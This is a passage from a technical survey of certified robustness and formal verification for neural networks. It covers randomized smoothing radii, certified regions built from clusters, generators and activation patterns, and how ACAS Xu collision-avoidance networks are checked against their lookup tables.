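3. Compute a lower confidence limit $\underline{p_A}$ on the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and an upper limit $\overline{p_B}$ for the runner-up.
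4. Return the leading label if the certified radius is at least ε. Otherwise, abstain and use the fallback.

The L2 radius, as *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives it, is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B})\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area to its left. Since the runner-up can't have more than the remaining probability, we can set $\overline{p_B} = 1 - \underline{p_A}$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$.

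The formula can be derived from the case of a flat boundary. If the base network has two labels and the input lies a distance $d$ from a flat boundary between them, a noisy copy stays on the original side with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$. Setting this probability equal to $p_A$ and solving for $d$ gives $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The theorem behind smoothing shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the smoothed label can't change within that distance, whatever the shape of the base network's boundaries. Brau and colleagues describe the same fact as a Lipschitz bound, because $\Phi^{-1}$ of each label's probability changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance.

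Suppose σ is 0.5 and 1,700 of 1,950 noisy copies get the label "stop". The observed share is 87.2%, and the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 84.7%. The certified radius is then about 0.51.

The confidence level leaves up to a 0.1% chance that the vote was misleading and the certificate is false. Over a million inputs, that allows about 1,000 false certificates on average. Cutting the chance to one in a million reduces the radius in the example only slightly, from 0.51 to about 0.48.

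Larger radii take more computation. If all 1,950 copies agreed, the radius would still be only about 1.35, because the lower limit would be 99.65% rather than 100%. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius would be about 1.9. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each took more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 seconds per image. At that speed, 2,000 copies would take about two seconds, while a camera recording 30 frames per second leaves 0.03 seconds for each frame.

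### How many familiar inputs go to the fallback?

Certified accuracy doesn't directly give the share of inputs that go to the fallback, because it leaves out inputs that have a certificate but the wrong label. The system would accept those too. If ordinary accuracy is $c$ and certified accuracy is $a$, at most $1-c$ of all inputs can be both certified and wrong, so

$$c - a \;\le\; \text{share sent to the fallback} \;\le\; 1 - a.$$

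Zargarbashi and colleagues report the share of certified images directly, so the figure for smoothing is exact. The table combines their results with those of Hu and colleagues.

| Method | Data | L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Sent to the fallback | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | 11–18% | 1 |
| Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% | 37–44% | 1 |
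| Lipschitz | CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 55.2% | 8–45% | 1 |
| Lipschitz | ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | 16–59% | 1 |
| Lipschitz | ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | 19–78% | 1 |
| Smoothing, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 56.1% | 30% | 2,000 |
| Smoothing, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.75 | 41.1% | 54% | 2,000 |
| Smoothing, vision transformer | ImageNet | 0.25 | 55.2% | 21% | 10,000 |
| Smoothing, vision transformer | ImageNet | 0.75 | 48.2% | 40% | 10,000 |

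The Lipschitz figures are the best among the Lipschitz networks that Hu and colleagues compared. The smoothing figures are baselines from a test of a faster method, so better ones may exist. The guarantees also differ, since smoothing allows a small chance of a false certificate.

Many of the accepted labels are wrong. With ResNet-50 at a radius of 0.14, the system accepts 70.1% of images, but only 56.1% of all images are both certified and correct, so one in five accepted labels is wrong. With the vision transformer at 0.25, it accepts more images and mislabels 30% of those it accepts. Requiring a radius of 0.75 lowers the error rate among accepted images to about 10% for ResNet-50 and 19% for the transformer, so a large radius is evidence, though not proof, that a label is correct.

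### Making smoothing cheaper

Several methods from 2026 are designed to avoid the thousands of noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a locally linear version of the network and reports that this is nearly ten times as fast. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote.

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most certificates with a confidence threshold. They take between 200 and 500 unlabelled images from the expected source and compute the full certificate for each. They choose the threshold so that images without a certificate rarely reach it when noise is added once. In use, the system takes a vote over 50 noisy copies of the input to get the label, then accepts the label if the confidence on one more noisy copy reaches the threshold.

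The builder sets a tolerance α, such as 5%, for how often the system may accept an input whose label an attacker has changed. Because an attacker can also push an input over the threshold, the target during calibration has to be stricter:

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

With α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.4% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. The method adds one imaginary error to its count as a precaution, so with 500 images it can't establish a rate below 1/501, or 0.2%. This probably explains why Zargarbashi and colleagues give no result for the basic method at a radius of 0.75.

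On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the threshold accepted 56% of images using 51 network runs, while full smoothing certified 70% using 2,000 runs. Running the full certificate on the images that the threshold rejected raised the share to 72% and took 829 runs on average. This share is slightly higher than with full smoothing alone because the threshold accepts some images that have no certificate.

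The saving requires giving up the guarantee for each input. The 5% limit is an average over future inputs, so the errors could be concentrated in one class. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for tasks such as auditing large datasets, where a limited number of mistakes is tolerable.

### Certificates for text

Text needs a different distance measure, because a number like 0.01 can't be added to a word. One option is to count edits to tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a language model they used to sort news articles into four topics. The smoothing method randomly changes the text instead of adding Gaussian noise.

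| Inserted tokens | Articles certified | Certified and correct | Sent to the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 84.7% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 75.2% | 22.1% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 60.3% | 38.2% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 38.2% | 61.2% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 14.5% | 85.4% |

If an attacker can insert only a few tokens, a system could try every possible original. Suppose the attacker may have added one token to a text that now has 40. The original is then either the received text or one of the 40 versions with a token removed. If the classifier gives all 41 the same label, it must give the original that label too. Checking for up to two insertions takes up to 821 runs, and checking for up to three can take more than 10,000, so smoothing soon takes less computation.

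The Lipschitz approach is difficult to apply to language models because their attention layers compare every pair of tokens by multiplying their values together. Doubling all the inputs makes these products four times as large, and Brau and colleagues explain that the resulting rate of change has no upper limit. Researchers have designed substitute layers with a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They do cite a 2025 method for other text classifiers that certifies a number of edits in a single run.

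A certificate for a language model can cover numerical inputs instead of text. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise to numerical features of network traffic and certifies an L2 ball around them. In its tests, the detector withstood transferred attacks more often than the certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. Such a gap is expected if the certified lower bound is valid, although a stronger attack could narrow it.

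All these systems choose from a fixed list of labels. For a model that writes free text, someone would first have to define which differences between two answers count as a change.

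## Can certified regions be made large enough to hold unseen data?

Certifying every input as it arrives takes computing time and sends many familiar inputs to the fallback. Regions certified before deployment take much less computing time to use, because the system only has to check whether an input lies inside one. But small boxes around training images contain practically no new images, so several groups have tried to certify larger regions, or regions whose shape follows the data more closely.

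The table compares four approaches.

| Approach | Certified region | Unseen inputs inside | Test at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | A ball around the centre of a group of similar training points | Not reported | Distance to each centre |
| Largest balls | A ball that extends to the nearest counterexample, or many such balls together | Not reported | Distance to each centre |
| Generated changes | Every version of one image that a generative model can produce within set limits | Not reported | A search for settings that reproduce the input |
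| Activation patterns | Every input that switches certain neurons on and others off | 84% of the test images of one digit | One run of the network and a comparison |

### Balls around groups of training points

Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, place their balls at the centres of groups of similar training points instead of at single points. They find the groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Their version also uses the labels:

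1. Run k-means with as many groups as there are labels.
2. If a group contains several labels, split it again in the same way. Continue until every group has only one label.
3. Draw a ball around the centre of each group. Its radius is the average distance of the group's points from the centre.
4. Rank the groups by density (the number of points divided by the radius) and run a verifier on the densest ones.

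The radius is an average, so many of a group's points lie outside its ball. Gopinath and colleagues accept this because points near the edge of a group may be close to another class.

The verifier tries to rule out each wrong label separately, so a partial result can still be useful. For a network that reads traffic lights, it may be enough to prove that the network never confuses green with red, even if it sometimes reads green as yellow.

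Gopinath and colleagues tested the method on a collision-avoidance network with five inputs. About 2.7 million labelled inputs formed 7,100 groups of more than one point. The verifier had 12 hours for each of the 40 densest groups. It proved 18 of these regions safe against every wrong label. In nine others it ruled out some wrong labels and timed out on the rest, and in three it timed out on all of them. Six regions contained counterexamples. Gopinath and colleagues don't account for the other four regions. When they restricted the search to more realistic situations, counterexamples remained in four of the six regions. Experts on the system agreed that these were real errors but considered them minor borderline cases.

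Gopinath and colleagues formed these groups using L2 distance, but their verifier could only handle L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. Their proofs therefore cover only part of each L2 ball. In five dimensions, an L1 ball fills only about 5% of the L2 ball with the same radius.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, extended the work and report 177 proved regions for the same task. Of these, 125 are safe against every wrong label and 52 against particular ones. They don't say how many regions they tried. The one region they describe in full has an L1 radius of 0.28 after rescaling of the inputs. If each rescaled input has a range of length 1, this region fills

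$$\frac{2^5}{5!} \times 0.28^5 \approx 0.046\%$$

of the input space, and 125 regions of that size would fill less than 6% of it even without overlapping.

The method failed on handwritten digits. The MNIST training images formed 4,524 groups of more than one image, and 3,029 images were left on their own. Gopinath and colleagues tried the ten densest groups, where they most expected the network to be stable, and found counterexamples in all ten. In eight of the groups, for each of the nine wrong labels, the verifier found an input that scored higher on that label than on the right one. In the other two, it did so for eight of the nine.

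A system can easily check at run time whether an input lies in a certified region, since it only needs the distance from the input to each centre. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose run-time guards that detect inputs outside the certified regions and trigger a fail-safe action. How often a guard would trigger that action depends on what share of inputs the regions cover, which neither paper reports.

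### Growing a ball to the nearest counterexample

A ball based on the data can be too large to prove or smaller than it needs to be. Chehade, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEVIS*, let the network determine the radius. For a centre $c$, they solve

$$\min_x \|x - c\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \le 0,$$

where $p$ selects the distance (L1, L2 or L∞) and $f(x)$ is positive when the network's output is acceptable. For a classifier, $f(x)$ can be the lead of the correct label over another label. The solution is the nearest counterexample, so every closer input is safe, and no larger ball with that centre could be. Solving the problem exactly requires a yes/no variable for each ReLU unit, to record whether it is on or off.

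Moving a ball's centre can allow a larger radius. Suppose the nearest counterexample on the left is 1 unit from the centre and the nearest on the right is 5 units away. The ball has a radius of 1, but if nothing else is in the way, a ball centred midway between the two counterexamples has a radius of 3. LEVIS-α, one of Chehade and colleagues' two algorithms, does this in several directions at once. It moves the centre to the average of the counterexamples it finds and repeats until the radius stops changing. Their second algorithm, LEVIS-β, places each new centre near the surface of an earlier ball, building a collection of balls that can fill irregular shapes a single ball can't.

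For a power-grid network with three inputs, the exact L∞ radius at a fixed centre was 16.2, compared with 4.5 from a bound based on the network's Lipschitz constant. Moving the centre gave radii three to nine times as large as those from methods that keep it fixed.

On MNIST, most of the balls that LEVIS-β found had a radius below 0.07, while the two closest test images were 0.33 apart. The centres also needn't look like digits, because the search follows counterexamples and random directions rather than data. The collection could therefore grow in volume without getting any closer to real handwritten digits.

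Even if the search followed the data, it would need at least $(1/0.14)^{10}$, or about 346 million, L∞ boxes of radius 0.07 to cover the ten-dimensional cube from the earlier calculation. Chehade and colleagues report an average of 1.34 seconds to solve the problem for one MNIST image. At that rate, solving it once per box would take almost 15 years on one machine.

An exact solver took 10.5 seconds per image. The faster method replaces most of the yes/no variables with continuous ones, so it can miss the nearest counterexample. The reported radius is then too large, and the ball contains inputs with the wrong label. Chehade and colleagues measured an error of 0.004 on MNIST. If that is an error in distance, it would be about 6% of a radius of 0.07. A safety case would need an exact check of each final ball.

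### Certifying the changes a generator can make

A pixel ball lets every pixel change independently, but real changes usually affect many pixels together. Fog lightens a whole photograph, and slanted handwriting shifts every stroke. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, learn such changes from examples. They train a generator $G$, a network that takes an image $\bar x$ and a list of numbers $z$, called a code, and returns an altered image. Leaving out some scaling, the region they certify is

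$$S(\bar x) = \{\,G(\bar x, z) : \|z\| \le r\,\}.$$

To certify the region, they connect the generator to the classifier and treat the two as one network whose input is the code. The verifier must prove that the classifier returns the label of $\bar x$ for every code of size at most $r$. A small change in the code can change many pixels a lot, so the region can reach much further than a provable pixel ball in the directions the generator has learned.

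The main technical difficulty is the generator's last layer, which typically applies a sigmoid, a smooth curve between 0 and 1, to each pixel. Many verifiers are built for ReLU units, which are made of straight pieces. Wu and colleagues therefore first bound each curve with straight lines above and below it. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they check whether it is consistent with the real curves. If it isn't, they tighten the bounds around that point and try again. For one pair of MNIST networks, this raised the average provable code size from 0.139 to 0.157, but also raised the average time per proof from 8 to 84 seconds.

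They tested the method on the first 100 correctly classified test images from each dataset, with a limit of 20 minutes per proof. The table gives the number of images certified for some of the changes they tried. A code size of 0.1 means something different for each generator, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Change | Code size 0.1 | Code size 0.2 | Code size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
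| Brightness (MNIST) | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Scale (MNIST) | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Shear, or slant (MNIST) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation (MNIST) | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Blur (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Fog (CIFAR-10) | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Each of these regions contains versions of one labelled image. A proof about slanted versions of one person's 7 doesn't cover another person's 7, unless the generator can turn the first 7 into the second.

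Even a real photograph of the same 7 at a slant may lie outside the region. If the code has fewer numbers than the image has pixels, the generator's outputs form a thin sheet in the space of all images, and sensor noise is enough to move a real image off it. The generator may also never have learned some kinds of change, such as patchy fog when all its training examples had even fog.

The theory that Wu and colleagues rely on promises only an approximate match. Under favourable training conditions, it says that for a real altered image $\tilde x$ there is very likely a code for which

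$$\|G(\bar x, z) - \tilde x\| \le \beta,$$

where β is small but not zero. To cover the real image, the verifier would also have to prove stability within β of every image the generator can produce. That brings back the pixel balls, this time around a whole sheet of images.

A run-time test has the same problem. For each reference image the new image might have come from, the system would have to search for a code that reproduces the new image exactly. Such a code will almost never exist, and the certificate doesn't cover approximate matches. Wu and colleagues propose the method only for evaluating networks before use. There, even a counterexample that looks like nothing a camera would record can be informative, because it shows that the generator needs more training.

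### Regions defined by neurons

Two images of the digit 1 can differ greatly in their pixels but turn many of the same neurons on and off. Geng and colleagues use these shared states to define a region. An activation pattern for a label lists the neurons that must be on, $A$, and the neurons that must be off, $D$. An input follows the pattern if it satisfies both lists, regardless of the states of the other neurons.

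For example, suppose the network in the two-cluster drawing has two neurons, max(0, 10 − x − y) and max(0, x + y − 10), whose values are its scores for class A and class B. All five class-A training points switch the first neuron on and the second off. This pattern holds exactly in the region x + y < 10. The score for A is positive there and the score for B is 0, which proves that the network labels every input in the region A. The region contains (3.0, 3.1), which all five certified boxes missed. It also contains (−20, −20), where there is no data, so the system still needs a novelty check.

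For a real network, Geng and colleagues find the pattern for a label in three steps:

1. Run the network on every training image with that label.
2. For each neuron $k$, calculate the share $p_k$ of these images that switch it on.
3. Put the neuron in $A$ if $p_k \ge \delta$ and in $D$ if $p_k \le 1 - \delta$. Leave it out otherwise.

The threshold δ lies between 0.5 and 1. At δ = 1, the lists include only neurons that did the same thing for every training image of the digit. Lowering δ adds neurons, so an input must satisfy more conditions and the region becomes smaller.

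At δ = 0.99, each listed neuron is in its listed state for at least 99% of the training images, but far fewer than 99% of the images may match the whole pattern, because it has hundreds of conditions and different images can fail different ones.

The verifier then tries to prove that

$$F_\ell(x) > F_j(x) \quad \text{for every other label } j \text{ and every } x \text{ that follows the pattern of } \ell,$$

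where $F_j(x)$ is the score for label $j$. There is no limit on how far $x$ may be from any training image. The lists also make the proof easier, because they settle the state of many neurons that the verifier would otherwise have to consider both on and off.

The run-time test adds very little computation. The system has to run the network once anyway, so the only extra step is comparing the states of the listed neurons with the pattern. If they all match, the proof applies to that input.

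### What the 84% refers to

Geng and colleagues used a verifier on an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons. At δ = 0.99, it proved that the network labels every input that follows the pattern for the digit 1 as a 1. The pattern holds for 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, or 84%. These 959 images are 9.6% of all 10,000 test images, although the paper's abstract gives the result as 84% of the data on MNIST. This is still a large improvement on boxes around the training images, which contained no test images.

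The next table shows how many test images follow a pattern at each threshold. The last two columns are totals over the ten digits.

| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern for 1 | All test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 29.2% | 1 |
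| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 7.8% | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, the patterns for all ten digits contain about 78% of the test images, but the verifier can't prove the pattern for 9. In another experiment on the same network, it found an input that follows this pattern but that the network labels as 4. The pattern therefore isn't a certified region, although 828 test images of a 9 follow it. The other nine patterns together contain about 70% of the test images, so certified regions could correctly cover at most that share at this threshold on this network.

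The matches in the last column matter because the network is certain to misread any image of a 7 that follows a proved pattern for 1. None of the 24 matches at δ = 0.99 involves the pattern for 1, but eight of the 208 at δ = 1 do. Geng and colleagues show several such images and argue that some have questionable labels, because a person might also read them as the network does.

The pattern for the digit 1 at δ = 1 contains 99% of the test images of 1s, but the verifier could not prove that the network labels every input in the pattern as 1. Even when Geng and colleagues considered only inputs within an L∞ distance of 0.2 of one image, the verifier could rule out just two of the nine wrong labels.

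The other patterns at δ = 1 have a similar problem. For any two digits, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both patterns. The network can't give that input both labels, so at least one of the two patterns contains a counterexample. Since this is true of every pair, even a perfect verifier could prove at most one of the ten patterns. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no input follows two patterns.

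The evidence on photographs is much weaker. A CIFAR-10 network with 2,568 neurons had no usable pattern at δ = 1. At lower thresholds, Geng and colleagues combined each pattern with a box around one test image and tried to rule out only one wrong label. They chose seven cases in which the box alone was known to contain a counterexample. The proof succeeded in three of the seven at δ = 0.9 with a box radius of 0.12, ten times the usual radius for this network. They don't report how many new photographs these regions contain, but the number is probably very small, since so few digits follow their patterns at δ = 0.9.

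### Removing conditions the proof doesn't need

The threshold selects neurons that behave consistently, but the proof may not need all of them. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) start with a pattern the verifier has proved and remove one neuron at a time. They put a neuron back only if the proof fails without it or takes more than five minutes. Fewer conditions mean a larger region, so more unseen inputs can follow the pattern.

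They also tried two faster methods. One removes a random set of neurons at each step. The other uses adversarial examples to guess which neurons the proof needs and calls the verifier only to check and correct the guess. The table gives their results for the digit 1 on an MNIST network of the same design as before.

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Verifier calls | Test images of a 1 that follow it |
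|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only, δ = 0.99 | 745 | 1 | 70% |
| One neuron at a time | 491 | 745 | 99% |
| Random sets of neurons | 559 | 27 | 94% |
| Guess from adversarial examples | 630 | 18 | 86% |

Removing one neuron at a time gave similar gains for the other digits discussed in detail, from 72% to 99% for the digit 0 and from 75% to 97% for the digit 4. However, it is slow. With a limit of five minutes per call, 745 calls could take two and a half days for a single digit.

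The starting figure of 70% is lower than the 84% in the 2022 paper, even though both use δ = 0.99 and the same network design. The later paper describes its baseline as consistent with the earlier one but doesn't explain the difference.

The 99% figure may also overstate coverage. In the 2024 paper, Geng and colleagues accept a pattern if the verifier proves it for every input that follows it, or only for those within a set distance of a reference image. If the proof holds for every such input, 99% is the coverage for that digit. If it holds only near the reference image, an input must also lie close to that image, so the coverage could be far lower.

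A proof for every input that follows the new method's pattern would be consistent with the failure at δ = 1, where the pattern also held 99% of the images. Suppose a neuron is on for 99.5% of the training images of a 1 and off for most of the counterexamples. The rule for δ = 1 leaves this neuron out of the pattern, but the new method keeps it because the proof depends on it. Two patterns can therefore hold almost the same number of real images even though only one excludes the counterexamples.

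The method also worked on a small medical network with 128 neurons that classifies breast-cancer cases with 95.6% accuracy. Removing neurons from the two patterns reduced them from 102 and 93 neurons to 31 and 32, and raised the share of test cases that match them from 81% to 95% for one class and from 80% to 94% for the other. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 114 cases, with 108 inside the patterns and 109 classified correctly. If the proofs need no distance limit, the patterns miss only one correctly classified case. With so few cases, each percentage could be off by about six points.

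Geng and colleagues estimate that removing neurons made the MNIST regions a million to a billion times larger in volume. This is a modest change in 784 dimensions, where making a region 2.7% wider in every direction increases its volume a billionfold.

Certified regions can leave much of the input space uncovered. In a two-dimensional slice of a collision-avoidance network's input space, certified boxes around three points filled 4% of the part where the right advice is a weak left turn. A pattern based on all the points in that part filled 26%, and removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32%.

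The largest network tested was VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers examined. It is too large for current verifiers, so the patterns were estimated from adversarial examples and left unproved. On average, each pattern contained about 40% of the training images of its class. The patterns also rejected every adversarial image in the test, which included 100 for each original. However, the attacks were designed only to fool the classifier, not to follow the pattern as well. An unproved pattern may still be useful as a monitor, but an input that follows it has no certificate.

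### Why larger regions are harder to prove

If a property holds throughout a region, it also holds throughout every smaller region inside it. Enlarging a region can add counterexamples but can't remove any, so a property that held throughout the original region may not hold throughout the larger one.

If a proof fails because the region contains a counterexample, as all ten groups of digits did, the builder has to exclude the counterexample or change the network. A faster verifier won't help. Excluding the counterexample usually means losing some familiar inputs too, like the 16% of 1s that don't follow the proved pattern.

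If the verifier runs out of time, as it did in at least 12 of the 40 collision-avoidance regions, the property may still be true. The builder can then split the region and try to prove the property on each piece. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, which is manageable, but halving the range of each of 784 pixels gives 2^784, which is far too many to check.

The network's errors are a further limit. A region proved for the label 1 can't contain any image that the network labels as something else, so the share of images that are both covered and correctly labelled can't exceed the network's accuracy, whichever regions the builder chooses.

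Training can make it possible to certify larger regions. Wu and colleagues trained one MNIST network in the ordinary way and another on digits altered by a generator. For each network, they then tried to certify 500 correctly classified images against slanting. At a code size of 0.1, they certified 62% of the images for the ordinary network and 87% for the one trained on altered digits. The second network was slightly less accurate on unaltered digits, at 97.2% compared with 97.9%.

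## Can the whole input domain be checked, with a fallback where the proof fails?

Regions built from training data leave gaps between them. A builder can avoid the gaps by dividing the whole operational domain (the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work) into pieces, as Wei and Liu did with their input set for human motion. The system uses a fallback on any piece where the proof fails, so every input in the domain has either a proof or a fallback. At run time, the system only has to check that each input value is within its stated range and find the piece that contains the input.

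The most developed example is a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose five-input networks DeepSafe also used to test its clusters.

### The task and its specification

ACAS Xu warns an unmanned aircraft about a nearby aircraft, called the intruder. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", meaning no manoeuvre is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

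The designers divided possible encounters into a grid of states, calculated the expected cost of each advisory in each state, and stored the costs in lookup tables. The system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the lowest cost. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each covers nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 MB.

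That is a lot of memory for an aircraft computer. Katz and colleagues report that 45 small networks trained to imitate the tables take less than 3 MB, but the networks only approximate the tables. The developers of the table-based system had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if a network passed that many without a failure, the rule of three would only put its failure rate below about two in a million encounters.

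The tables give an answer for every state on the grid, so a verifier can check whether the network's advisories match them, as well as whether the advisories are stable. The domain is also easy to state, since Pagetti (2023) defines it as a preset range for each input.

A network that agrees perfectly with the table may still be unsafe, because it would have any faults the table has. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that a good collision-avoidance system should have, and proved several of them on some of the networks. Boniol and colleagues later checked the same properties on the tables and found that four of the ten fail in at least one table.

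### A network with a store of exceptions

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combine a network with the parts of the table that it fails to reproduce:

1. Cut the domain into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points in the table.
2. List the advisories that the table gives at the corners of each box.
3. Try to prove that the network gives only advisories from this list, for every state in the box.
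4. If the proof fails, save the table entries for that box in a store.

If $\text{NN}(b)$ is the set of advisories the network can give in box $b$, and $\text{LUT}(b)$ is the set of advisories in the table at its corners, the property to prove is

$$\text{NN}(b) \subseteq \text{LUT}(b).$$

In flight, the system first checks whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table entry. Otherwise, it runs the network.

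The verifier doesn't have to settle every box. If it runs out of time on a box where the network is correct, that box goes into the store unnecessarily, which uses some memory but doesn't affect safety.

Damour and colleagues simplified the task by assuming that the aircraft have no vertical separation and fly at constant speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. That leaves three inputs and 304,000 boxes. For each network they tried, a fast bounding method ran for about 15 minutes, and exact solvers then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it left unproved. Letting both speeds vary would give 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same rate, the exact solvers would need eight to ten months per network, and boxes with five varying inputs would probably be harder to prove. They argue that their fixed speeds are usually the worst case, but the proofs don't extend to other speeds.

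Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, summarise the results for two network designs. The networks agreed with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of states, and their stores took 162 kB and 39 kB. The agreement rates are almost equal, yet one store is four times the size of the other. That is possible because the rate counts individual states, while the store contains every box with a failed proof. (The summary also gives 122 and 218 MB for the networks themselves. This is hard to reconcile with Boniol and colleagues' figure of 53 kB for one network of similar size, or with the 3 MB for all 45.)

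In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so a proof means that the network gives that advisory throughout the box. The property is weaker in the other 13%. If the table gives a strong left turn at some corners of a box and a strong right turn at the others, the network could switch back and forth between the two inside the box and the proof would still succeed.

### Checking every grid point

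Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center replaced the proofs with a complete list of the grid points where each network's advisory differed from the table's. They made the list by running each network on every grid point. The networks never had to generalise from a sample, so the team trained them on all the points, and overfitting did no harm.

They used two open-source systems based on early prototypes. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

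| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per advisory | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

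The times are for a desktop processor. An aircraft computer would be slower, but the system has a full second for each advisory.

If there are $N$ grid points, the network gets a share $a$ of them right, and each stored point takes $b$ bytes, then

$$\text{total size} = \text{size of the networks} + N(1-a)\,b.$$

HCAS has 2.15 million grid points, and the networks get about 7,500 of them wrong. Storing those points takes about 1.5 MiB, at roughly 210 bytes each. Worse networks would need a larger store, but the combined system would still agree with the table at every grid point.

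Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that a full table needs, but the comparison overstates the saving. The 4 GiB table belongs to a much larger system and contains a score for every advisory, while HCAS and VCAS need only the final advisory at each of their own grid points. A plain list with one byte per point would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, in both cases less than the networks and store combined. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact store could reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB.

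The real systems also cover many more situations. HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu allows speeds up to about 1,000. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion states for each part of ACAS Xu that corresponds to one HCAS network. The figure for ACAS Xa, which VCAS imitates, is about 130 million. These grids are roughly 22,000 and 32 times as large as the HCAS and VCAS grids they tested.

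Memory is a larger problem than time. Checking 1.2 billion states at 20 microseconds each would take less than seven hours, but if the network still got 0.35% of them wrong, the store would have 4.2 million entries and take about 880 MB in the current format. Christensen and colleagues cite a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory. A compact format might shrink the store to about 90 MB, but that covers only one part of the system, and a network may make more mistakes on a more complicated table.

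### Between the grid points

The state in a real encounter rarely falls exactly on a grid point, so the system from the German Aerospace Center rounds each state to the nearest one before using the store or the network. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposed rounding for the same family of networks five years earlier.

 

As that 2021 paper explains, rounding replaces a continuous range of inputs with a finite list that a computer can check one by one. The network never receives an input between grid points, so it can't behave unexpectedly there.

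Each grid point now has a cell around it in which every state gets the same advisory, and the cells cover the domain without gaps. However, the check proves only that the system gives the table's advisory for the nearest grid point, which may not be the best advisory for the actual state. The grid angles in HCAS are 9° apart, so rounding can change each angle by up to 4.5°. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, a 4.5° error in its direction shifts its position sideways by nearly 800 feet. Grid distances are 25 feet apart at very close range and 8,000 feet apart at the far end.

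How much this matters depends on what the original system does between grid points, and the sources disagree about that. Boniol and colleagues write that ACAS Xu uses the nearest table entry. If so, a network with the same rounding gives the same advisory as the table everywhere. Christensen and colleagues write that the original implementations interpolate, estimating the costs from the surrounding grid points. In that case, the network and the original system can give different advisories between grid points even if they agree at every grid point.

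Suppose lower scores are better, and at 9,000 feet turning scores 10 and staying on course scores 30, while at 11,000 feet they score 12 and 8. For an intruder at 10,200 feet, interpolation gives 11.2 for turning and 16.8 for staying on course, so the aircraft should turn. Rounding to 11,000 feet gives "clear of conflict", which means staying on course.

The boxes from 2021 cover such states without rounding. But this box has different advisories at its corners, so the proof would allow the network to give either one. The proof is much more useful when all corners have the same advisory. That advisory has the lowest cost at every corner, so it also has the lowest interpolated cost everywhere inside the box. The network, the rounded table and the interpolated table then all agree. The choice between a grid check and a continuous proof therefore matters mainly near the boundaries between advisories.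 Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee to continuous regions for future work.

### Agreement where a manoeuvre is needed

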